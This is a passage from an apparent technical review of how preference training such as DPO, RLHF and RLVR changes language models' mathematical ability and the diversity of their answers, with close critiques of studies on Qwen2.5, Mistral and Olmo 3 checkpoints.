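The choice of pairs also matters when the loss is close to ordinary DPO. In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) trained three versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. One set of pairs matched random correct solutions with random incorrect ones, and the other used "hard negatives", which are wrong solutions that look convincing and are mostly sound.

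In one example, a customer buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted total of $10.80, but then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20 and gives the change as $8.00 instead of $9.20. An automatic checker found such cases by scoring solutions for missing steps, contradictions, faulty algebra and other errors, and reduced about 600,000 solutions to roughly 10,000 pairs.

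| Starting model | Test | Before | Random pairs | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| Instruct | GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| SFT on mathematics | MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
| SFT on mathematics | GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Math-Instruct | MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| Math-Instruct | GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

Random pairs lowered the MATH score by about a point in all three models and slightly raised the GSM8K score. Hard negatives raised MATH scores by 1.5 to 1.9 points and GSM8K scores by 2.3 to 3.8. The random-pair results are averages over five runs, which usually differed by about half a point, so the small losses on MATH are probably real.

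Lu and colleagues suggest that final answers are a less reliable guide to a solution's quality on MATH than on GSM8K. A MATH solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, or fail because of one slip after several good steps. GSM8K problems are simpler, so a right answer more often means the reasoning was right too. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

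It also doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of rejected solutions, because the checker influenced which solutions counted as chosen and each hard-negative pair had a weight in the loss. The weight partly counteracted the selection rule, since the rule favoured wrong solutions the model was confident in, while the weight was larger when confidence was low. Training on the same hard negatives with equal weights would show whether the weighting contributed anything.

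DPO can produce larger gains. The Qwen2.5 model in the study by Zhang and colleagues gained about seven points on MATH after iterative DPO, which collects new preference pairs between rounds of training. Those pairs may have matched the model's current mistakes better than a fixed set, but there was no comparison with a single round.

DPO may also leave mathematical ability almost unchanged. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) scaled the weight changes that DPO had made to Zephyr, a general chat model, and added them to its SFT checkpoint. Accuracy on 150 GSM8K problems was 37% both without the changes and with them at normal strength, but fell to 23% at 1.5 times that strength. Accuracy on 200 MATH problems fell from 7% to 4% at normal strength, but that is a difference of about six problems and could easily be due to chance.

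### Mathematics after the next stage

Developers often follow preference training with RLVR on mathematics, so a finished model's scores may not show an earlier loss. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the OLMo 2 models, reports that after DPO and a first round of RLVR, the 13-billion-parameter model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development version. The developers ran another round on GSM8K's training problems and then one on MATH's, and both scores rose.

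A preference stage can also make later mathematics training more effective. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints, one after SFT alone and the other after SFT and DPO. The DPO model consistently performed better at the end, though the SFT model nearly caught up on AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems. The two runs used slightly different problems because the researchers filtered the data separately for each starting point. DPO also made Olmo 3's answers less varied, but the model became more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in many attempts.

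### A sweep of β in three base models

DPO's effect on an ability could depend on β, even when the starting model is the same. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tested 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1 on the base versions of Mistral 7B, LLaMA-2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, none of which had been through SFT. For each value, Pollanen added small matrices to a fresh copy of the base model and trained them for 200 steps, with four preference pairs per step. The paper doesn't name the preference dataset, so it is unclear whether the pairs involved logic or mathematics.

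Pollanen did not have the models write solutions for the main tests. Each test item, or probe (not a classifier here), had a correct and an incorrect answer, and the score compared their log-probabilities per token:

probe margin = log π(correct|x) / |correct| − log π(incorrect|x) / |incorrect|

A positive value means the model favours the correct answer. Arithmetic and logic had three items each, output format had four, and sycophancy and negation had two each. The table shows some results for Mistral.

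| β | Arithmetic | Logic | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.81 | −0.40 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 2.34 | −0.65 | 3.1 |
| 0.006 | 2.66 | −0.23 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | 2.67 | 0.16 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | 2.71 | −0.06 | 5.0 |
| 0.010 | 2.75 | 0.04 | 5.3 |
| 0.012 | 2.72 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| 0.020 | 2.67 | −0.02 | 5.0 |
| 0.100 | 2.47 | −0.38 | 8.3 |

The arithmetic score was clearly positive at every value of β and hardly varied across most of them. The logic score was negative at both ends of the range but positive at three values near 0.01. Pollanen compares this to a phase transition, a sudden change of state such as freezing. LLaMA-2's logic score stayed negative, and Qwen's scores changed smoothly.

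The sign change is much less impressive when the items are considered individually. One of the three logic items had a positive score at every β, another never did, and the third did only at β = 0.001, where the average logic score was lowest. So the average became positive near β = 0.01 because the scores shifted, without the model starting to favour the correct answer on any additional item.

Chance could account for much of that shift. The logic scores of five runs at β = 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13, while the highest logic score in the sweep was only 0.16. The sweep also doesn't include the untrained models, so it shows how the results vary with β, not whether DPO improved or harmed logic.

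Pollanen also reports that Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K peaked at β = 0.02. The paper calls the logic scores there "strongly negative", but the score was −0.02, among the closest to zero in the sweep. Pollanen also treated the GSM8K accuracy of zero at β = 0.002 as missing data. The GSM8K results are therefore poor evidence that benchmark scores can rise while reasoning declines.

### What a larger β means

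Pollanen describes a larger β as stronger "alignment pressure". In the standard derivation, which Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) also follow in *LSC-DPO*, a larger β means nearly the opposite, because it penalises departures from the reference model more heavily.

The confusion is understandable, because β also multiplies the preference signal in the DPO loss. With m for how much more the chosen answer's log-probability has risen than the rejected one's, the gradient for a single pair is

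∇ loss = −β · σ(−βm) · ∇m

At the start of training m is zero, so a larger β gives a larger gradient. But as m grows, a larger β also makes the factor σ(−βm) shrink sooner. The factor falls to 0.1 when m reaches about 22 if β is 0.1, but only when m reaches about 4,400 if β is 0.0005. A larger β can therefore mean stronger early updates but a smaller total change, and in a run of only 200 steps either effect could dominate. Pollanen's discussion suggests that the KL effect may limit the updates at high β, which fits the standard interpretation better than the idea that a higher β applies stronger pressure.

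If the reported preference margins include the factor β, as the margin in the DPO loss does, they also suggest that the models trained with the smallest β had moved much further from the reference model on these pairs. Mistral's margin of 1.4 at β = 0.0005 would then correspond to an m of 2,800, and its margin of 8.3 at β = 0.1 to an m of only 83.

### Preference margins and logic scores

Pollanen found a correlation of −0.91 between LLaMA-2's preference margin and its logic score across the 13 values of β. Developers who picked the model with the largest margin in this sweep would have tended to pick one with a lower logic score. This agrees with Yuan's finding that a large margin is weak evidence of how much ability a model has kept.

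A correlation shows how consistently two quantities vary together, but not how much either changes. Pollanen describes LLaMA-2's logic as "frozen" because it stayed negative even when the learning rate varied by a factor of 20. The correlation may therefore reflect very small changes on three items, and it doesn't show that the model lost an ability to reason. The margin and logic both depend on β, so the correlation also doesn't establish that a larger margin harms logic when β is fixed. In Mistral, the correlation for logic was +0.27.

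### The hysteresis test

Pollanen tested whether DPO shows hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on its history as well as its current conditions. Iron, for example, can stay magnetised after the external field is gone. Pollanen trained Mistral along two paths that both ended with β at 0.01. Path A used this value for 200 steps. Path B used 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for another 200.

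Averaged over five runs, the logic score was 0.29 after path A and −0.12 after path B. Format scores were also lower after path B (−1.02 versus −0.76). The difference in logic was significant in a paired t-test (p = 0.032). A rank test gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value it can produce with five pairs of runs.

Pollanen concludes that training at a higher β did damage that the lower β could not undo. But path B also had twice as many training steps, and Pollanen reports no run of 400 steps with β at 0.01 throughout. If such a run also ended near −0.12, the extra training would be enough to explain the loss.

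The averages are also unstable. The single run at β = 0.01 in the main sweep had a logic score of 0.04, while the five path A runs with the same β and number of steps averaged 0.29. Differences between runs with the same settings can therefore be larger than the supposed effect of moving from one value of β to the next.

### Answers lost and gained

Even a well-measured average can hide changes in which problems a model solves. A model that solves 60 of 100 problems before training and 60 afterwards may have kept the same 60, or it may have lost 15 and gained 15 others. Harmon and colleagues therefore count lost and gained answers separately:

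F = share of questions answered correctly before and incorrectly after

G = share of questions answered incorrectly before and correctly after

change in accuracy = G − F

(They call G backward transfer.) Guessing can produce such changes even when a model's knowledge stays the same. Two models that guess independently between two options will produce F = 0.25 and G = 0.25, although neither has learned or forgotten anything. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. If a is the accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). The expected number of lost answers due to chance is then

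F_chance = (1 − a_before)(1 − a_after) / (k − 1)

Suppose accuracy on a test with four options falls from 80% to 70% because the model loses correct answers on 10% of the questions and gains none. The loss expected from chance, F_chance, is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.02, so the corrected loss is 8%. The paper gives about 6% here, which doesn't follow from its formula. The gain expected from chance is also 2%, so the correction normally leaves the difference between gains and losses unchanged.

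The table shows the corrected results for base models and their instruction-trained versions, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Mathematics lost | Mathematics gained | Logic lost | Logic gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.7 | 18.9 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.2 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.5 | 15.9 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 6.8 | 21.7 | 14.1 | 11.7 |
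| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 | 19.3 | 10.9 | 17.0 |

In Qwen2.5 3B, average accuracy on logic hardly changed, although about a fifth of the answers switched between right and wrong. Larger Qwen2.5 models generally lost fewer correct answers in logic. In mathematics, every model gained more correct answers than it lost, but the losses were still between 4% and 8%.

These figures compare a base model with a finished one, so they describe the effect of post-training as a whole. Harmon and colleagues suspect that much of the gain comes from better use of existing knowledge, since a trained assistant can answer plain questions that a base model needs examples to understand. They also caution that when a model loses the ability to answer a question, it may still have the knowledge but have stopped using it.

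Some losses come from answers in the wrong format. Harmon and colleagues noticed that several code-reasoning models gave a number when the test required an option letter, or put the answer inside a program. The mathematics version of Qwen2.5 Instruct lost points on many questions in other subjects because it often ignored the required format and sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

The correction for guessing doesn't cover all random variation either. Harmon and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model that solves a problem half the time may appear to lose or gain the ability to solve it without any training. Testing the same checkpoint twice would show how often this happens. Using that baseline, researchers could apply the method to the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 or Tulu 3 and count the answers gained or lost through preference training alone.

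### No arithmetic circuit traced through preference training

No published study appears to have located a model's arithmetic circuit and then examined the same circuit after preference training. The evidence that preference training changes how models perform in mathematics or logic is therefore behavioural, consisting of scores and answer probabilities. These can't establish whether a model scores lower because its ability to calculate is damaged or because it fails to use an intact ability.

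Several studies come close to showing how preference training changes the circuits that perform arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues measured connections throughout the network but did not identify the ones that perform arithmetic. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares circuits for competition mathematics after SFT, distillation from a stronger model and GRPO. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists studies of DPO checkpoints that examine how models follow instructions or use a supplied text, but none that examines arithmetic.

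The methods for such a study already exist. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) located arithmetic circuits in 13 base models, including two from the Olmo 3 family. They gave each model pairs of problems such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the difference between the model's answers. They took the 1% of neurons that contributed most as the circuit for problems written in digits.

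Median accuracy was 87.4% on problems written in digits but 36.4% on the same problems written in English words. In 12 of the 13 models, the circuit for digits was more active on English problems that the model solved than on those it got wrong. When the circuit was barely active, the answer was almost always wrong. Strong activity made a correct answer more likely but did not guarantee one.

Repeating this at the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 could help explain a drop in accuracy. If the circuit became less active on problems the model had previously solved, the model probably stopped using it for those problems. If the circuit stayed just as active and still worked when patched into the SFT model, the problem would more likely be in a later step, such as writing out the answer.

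The experiment would also need a control task, because DPO could change many circuits at once. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) provides a suitable one. The study asked five models either to calculate an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 or to spell out the same expression in words, and found different circuits for the two tasks. If DPO changed the calculation circuit but not the spelling circuit, that would be good evidence that preference training had affected arithmetic itself and not just how the model reads numbers.

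## Variety of answers across the training stages of Olmo 3

A model can become more accurate while its answers to the same prompt become more alike. Output diversity is how much those answers differ, and researchers call a severe loss of it mode collapse. A collapsed chat model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. Variety matters for fiction and brainstorming, for questions on which people reasonably disagree, and for hard problems where it helps to sample many solutions.

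### How the RLHF optimum can narrow answers

The RLHF solution given earlier multiplies the probabilities of answers with equal rewards by the same factor, exp(r/β), so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model. If the reward measured only quality, training would make bad jokes less likely but would not favour one joke over another that was equally good.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add one assumption, which is that raters slightly favour familiar text. They measure familiarity by the reference model's log-probability and give it a weight α in the reward:

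r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

Substituting this into the solution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must still be divided by its sum over all answers. When α is positive, γ is greater than one, and raising probabilities to a power above one shifts probability towards answers that were already likely.

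Suppose three equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, so that γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With γ = 5, the probabilities would be 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. This can happen even if raters don't dislike the rarer jokes, because a slight preference for the familiar one decides between answers that are otherwise equal.

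*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that disagreement between raters can reduce the variety of answers in a similar way. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 higher. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by e^4.05 ≈ 58, so a model that began with equal probabilities would give answer A 98% of the time.

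Rewarding all correct answers equally doesn't add variety that the reference model lacks. Suppose a model gives one correct solution 45% of the time, another correct solution 5% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If training removes the wrong answers and rewards both solutions equally, their shares become 90% and 10%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with equal rewards and a weak KL penalty, the distribution that maximizes the training objective tends to be concentrated on a few answers.

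### Evidence that raters favour familiar text

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher likelihood tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, with standard errors of 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when the difference in likelihood was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

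They then took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five base models. The preferred answer was the more likely one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. (The paper's text gives the excess over chance as 4 to 12 points, but its chart shows values as low as 1.6.) GPT-4 rated the answers in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so the bias is not limited to human raters.

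Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-likelihoods averaged per token, but the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so their α has to be divided by the answer's length in tokens. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.57, the exponent for answers of 200 tokens would be only 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 200) ≈ 1.03, compared with 6.7 without that division. The effect would still be noticeable, because whole answers differ enormously in probability. If one of two such answers had an average log-probability per token 0.25 higher than the other, the bias would multiply its odds relative to the other by e^1.43 ≈ 4.2.

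It is also unclear how much of the preference is for familiarity itself. Raters may prefer the clearer of two correct answers, and clear writing may be easier to predict. Length may also matter. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a study of how to measure diversity, notes that text becomes easier to predict as a response goes on, so longer answers tend to have higher average likelihoods. If raters prefer longer answers, they will therefore appear to prefer familiar ones.

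The bias towards predictable writing is less clear in small AI judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) showed pairs of short stories to OLMo 2 7B and Zephyr at each stage of their training and asked which was better. The OLMo 2 base model slightly preferred the more predictable story, while the estimates for Zephyr showed a slight preference for the less predictable one. Post-training did not raise the measured preference for predictable stories by as much as one percentage point in either family, though with only ten story prompts, the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 2.7 points on a typical pair. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to increase judges' preference for predictable writing much, at least in models of this size.

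### Measuring variety in 13 checkpoints

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to find out when variety disappears. They tested the base model and 12 models trained from it:

- Three come from the Think line, after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The SFT data consist of about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
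- Three come from the Instruct line, after the same kinds of stages. Its SFT data have no reasoning traces and come from more sources, including several GPT models.
- Six come from RL-Zero, in which reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

Each model answered up to 817 prompts from each of 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. It wrote 16 answers per prompt with the same sampling settings, and Karouzos and colleagues removed any written reasoning before comparing them. They used four measures:

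- EAD measures variety of wording. It counts the distinct word sequences in the 16 answers and divides by the number expected if the words had been drawn at random. For U distinct sequences among T in total, and a vocabulary of size V, it equals U / ( V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T) ). The correction is needed because longer answers contain more distinct sequences by chance.
- SBERT diversity measures variety of meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers. Identical answers score 0.
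- NLI diversity measures logical variety. A classifier estimates whether statements in one answer imply or contradict those in another. A score near 0 means the answers imply each other, 1 means they are neutral, and above 1 means they contradict each other more than they agree.
- The Vendi score estimates how many really different answers there are among the 16. It equals exp( −Σ λ_i log λ_i ), where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities divided by 16.

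If a model gives eight copies each of two completely unrelated answers, the two nonzero eigenvalues are 0.5 and the Vendi score is 2. The SBERT score is 0.53, because 64 of the 120 pairs combine unrelated answers. With 15 copies of one answer and one copy of the other, the Vendi score falls to 1.26 and the SBERT score to 0.125. Both scores use the same vectors, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

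### Where the variety disappeared

The table shows the change in SBERT diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Both full lines ended with about a third of the original variety, but they lost it at different stages. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 different answers to about 1.8. On GSM8K, it fell to 1.3 in the finished Think model, close to the score in the example where 15 of 16 answers are the same.

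The answers lost variety in meaning more than in wording. On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, the Think line's answers became more similar in meaning (its SBERT score fell from 0.41 to 0.09) while their wording became more varied (its EAD score rose from 0.24 to 0.74). The finished model's NLI score stayed slightly above 1, so its answers still contradicted each other at times, but Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects different points of view or incoherence.

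Sampling settings explain little of this. The study sampled the base model at a lower temperature than its developers recommend, but this reduced the model's SBERT diversity by only 11% on average.

### Data against method

Think and Instruct went through the same methods in the same order, so the methods alone can't explain why the two lose variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Two teacher models with similar training would write similar solutions, and a model that imitates them learns that narrow range. A model trained on more varied sources would have more variety left for DPO to remove.

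This comparison is confounded because Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. Think SFT reduced diversity to 38% of the base level and Instruct SFT then raised it to 62%, so the −38 in the table is the combined result of both rounds. Imitating broader data can evidently restore some variety, but nobody knows how much the same data would have preserved if training had started from the base model.

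Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO reduced variety only slightly in the Think line because little was left to remove. But DPO removed 37% of the variety left after SFT in the Instruct line and only about 11% in the Think line, so the starting level doesn't fully explain the gap. The preference data also differed, as only the Instruct line added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT. Running each DPO dataset on each SFT checkpoint would separate the effect of the data from that of the starting model.

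Within these averages, the changes also differed widely between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO lowered diversity by 53 points on news summaries from CNN/DailyMail and by 63 on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict a program's output. On GSM8K, DPO raised diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. The news summaries became less diverse but much better, with an AI judge preferring them to reference summaries 20% of the time before DPO and 95% afterwards.

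### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

Most of the RL-Zero models had not changed much, so their 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 49.8% to 61.0%, compared with 56.0% for the base model, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. One exception was a code model trained for longer. Its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 1.6% to 66.5% and its answers there stayed as varied as before, but its correct programs were more alike than the base model's few correct ones.

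Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think regained some variety in the last stage because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model might start producing again answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed. But Instruct was also trained without the penalty, and it lost variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that maximising the average reward itself pushes a model towards one outcome and that the KL penalty only counteracts this.

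The penalty's effect also depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and compared a strong KL penalty with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier. On the PantryPlan task, the penalty kept more variety among correct solutions (0.93 against 0.56 with rehearsal, on the study's scale), and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, the penalty again kept more variety, but the model solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, against 82% with rehearsal. The penalty keeps the model close to the starting model, so it preserves that model's weaknesses along with its variety.

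### Why earlier studies blamed different stages

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which SFT maintained diversity and RLHF reduced it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that attributed the loss of diversity to DPO. After alignment, the answers to 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions all had the same meaning. Other work has attributed the loss to the reward step in creative tasks, DPO in stories, and SFT in reasoning.

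On TruthfulQA, the Instruct and Think lines of Olmo 3 lost the most diversity at different training stages. The Instruct line lost 8 points at SFT and 48 at DPO, which agrees with Liu. The Think line lost 66 points at SFT and 13 at DPO. A researcher who had results for only one line could reasonably draw the wrong conclusion about which stage reduced diversity most in the other.

OLMo 2 7B is a useful check because it belongs to an earlier family with different data. *I've Seen How This Goes* measured its diversity by showing ten answers one after another to a separate base model and recording how surprising the last one still was. It multiplied that figure by a measure of coherence so that nonsense would not count as variety. On 150 general instructions, the score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. SFT accounted for about three quarters of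 the loss and DPO for about a fifth. The base model received plain prompts while the others used a chat template, so part of the drop from the base model to SFT may come from the format.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found a similar order when they measured how predictable each stage's stories were to a base model from another family. After SFT, stories were 9.2% less surprising per token in OLMo 2 and 24.9% less in Zephyr. DPO made them no more predictable to that base model, but it did make them more predictable to each family's own final model. DPO had moved the writing further towards a style specific to the family, which a measure based only on another family's model would miss.

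SFT does not always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT could leave a model either less or more varied than the data it was meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. Studies that compare an SFT model with its RLHF version but leave out the base model will miss any variety that SFT removed.

### Fewer errors or fewer correct solutions

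Some loss of variety is desirable. If a base model gives eight different wrong answers and a trained model gives none, the trained model's answers are less varied because they are better. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated SBERT diversity twice for tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 answers (D_a) and once for the correct ones only (D_c). The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

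( D_c,base − D_c,trained ) / ( D_a,base − D_a,trained )

The table applies this to their averages for the base model and the finished Instruct model.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of loss among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
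| Simple programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues report 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The MBPP figure is hard to reconcile with their averages, but both calculations put IFEval highest and HumanEval lowest. On HumanEval, most of the base model's variety came from programs that didn't work.

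The comparison has a selection problem, because D_c covers only prompts that the model answered correctly at least twice. The base model solves fewer problems, and probably easier ones, so the two averages are over different sets of problems. The method also can't be used for tasks without checkable answers. On such tasks, base models often drift off the subject, and some of their apparent variety may be useless.

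Preference training can make correct answers less varied without improving accuracy. On algebra problems, DPO reduced D_c in the Instruct line from 0.110 to 0.067, while accuracy fell from 56% to 51%. On geometry, D_c fell from 0.140 to 0.082 and accuracy from 26% to 23%. Removing errors can't explain the loss of variety in these two cases. On GSM8K, by contrast, DPO raised D_c from 0.098 to 0.137 and accuracy from 73% to 77%.

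For code, the result also depends on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs by breaking each into a tree of operations and counting the parts that two programs share. By this measure, DPO made the Instruct line's correct MBPP programs more varied (0.683 → 0.777), but when measured with an embedding model designed for code, they became more alike (0.179 → 0.118). The two measures disagreed in the same way on HumanEval.

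### Accuracy over many samples

Varied answers are useful when a model can try a problem several times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Majority voting takes the most common final answer across the attempts. The table shows results for both with 16 attempts on GSM8K.

| Model | One answer | Majority vote | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.0% | 80.4% | 94.8% |
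| Instruct after SFT | 73% | 84.4% | 95.4% |
| Instruct after DPO | 77% | 86.4% | 96.2% |
| Instruct, finished | 80% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 61.0% | 83.2% | 95.8% |

The base model can solve almost all the problems that the trained models can. Post-training mainly made the models more reliable on each attempt, and the finished Think model answered about 93% of problems correctly the first time. Voting over repeated answers raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 24 points for the base model, because its answers were nearly the same each time.

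Voting helps more when a model's answers vary more, even at the same accuracy. The mathematics version of RL-Zero and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49% on algebra. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

On harder problems, less varied answers can limit how many problems a model solves when given many attempts. In the Instruct line, DPO lowered pass@16 on geometry from 61.0% to 54.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 63.3%. The finished Think model got more geometry problems right on the first attempt, but its pass@16 was only 59.7%. On TruthfulQA, pass@16 was 28.5% for the base model and fell from 21.5% to 13.8% during DPO in the Think line. Voting made every model less accurate on TruthfulQA because the most common answer was often the misconception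 the question was designed to test.

DPO doesn't always lower pass@k, as Olmo 3's AIME results above showed. A model whose answers vary less does better over many attempts if training moved probability from wrong answers to rare correct ones.

The variety of a model's answers before reinforcement learning may also affect how much the model gains from that training, but the evidence conflicts. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared five SFT checkpoints in three runs each. Checkpoints with higher entropy, meaning less certainty about the next token, tended to reach a higher pass@10 during reinforcement learning (rank correlation 0.69). *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) also started from checkpoints with different entropy, but their pass@16 scores on geometry problems after reinforcement learning were 72.4%, 73.4%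 and 73.5%, too close to distinguish.

### Bringing the variety back

The Think models' written reasoning could lead them to the same answer each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving the models an empty reasoning section, so that they answered directly. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but SBERT diversity hardly changed (0.051 to 0.052). Results on most other tasks were similar. They conclude that the loss of variety lies in the models' weights rather than in the format of the answers.

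The results for summaries don't fit this conclusion, although the paper's text says that variety recovered on no task. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On CNN/DailyMail it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. But the summaries also got much worse. Their win rate against reference summaries fell from 38% to 13% on TL;DR and from 98% to 50% on CNN/DailyMail, so much of the recovered variety may consist of bad summaries. The models had also never trained on empty reasoning sections, so the test may disrupt more than the format.

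Changing the prompt can recover more of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models to write five answers and give a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. When asked to name a US state, models mostly answered California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to list states with probabilities, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus. The model still had information about the less common answers and could use it when the prompt called for a range. Karouzos and colleagues' claim that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem is therefore too strong, since they tested only one such change.

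Stronger training can also make prompts less effective. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions about cultural values, such as whether to put individual freedom or the group first. Every training answer favoured the same side. After SFT, DPO or RLHF, the models took that side by default, including on new topics and when answering in their own words. With more training, or a weaker KL penalty in DPO and RLHF, they also became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly prompted to.

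Dierking and colleagues then asked the models which of two answers expressed a given view. On most questions where the models failed to take the other side when instructed, they could no longer identify the matching answer either, so they were not simply refusing. But fine-tuning them only to recognise the views restored much of their ability to adopt the other side and mostly left their default answers unchanged. This recovery suggests that the one-sided training didn't completely erase the opposing view, even though it was far more extreme than training on an ordinary preference dataset.

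## Fiction and poetry

A model's stories may become more alike, or each story may become flatter, even as readers like them more. The diversity measures in the previous section compare several answers to one prompt, so they can't detect changes within a single story. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes at each stage of training.

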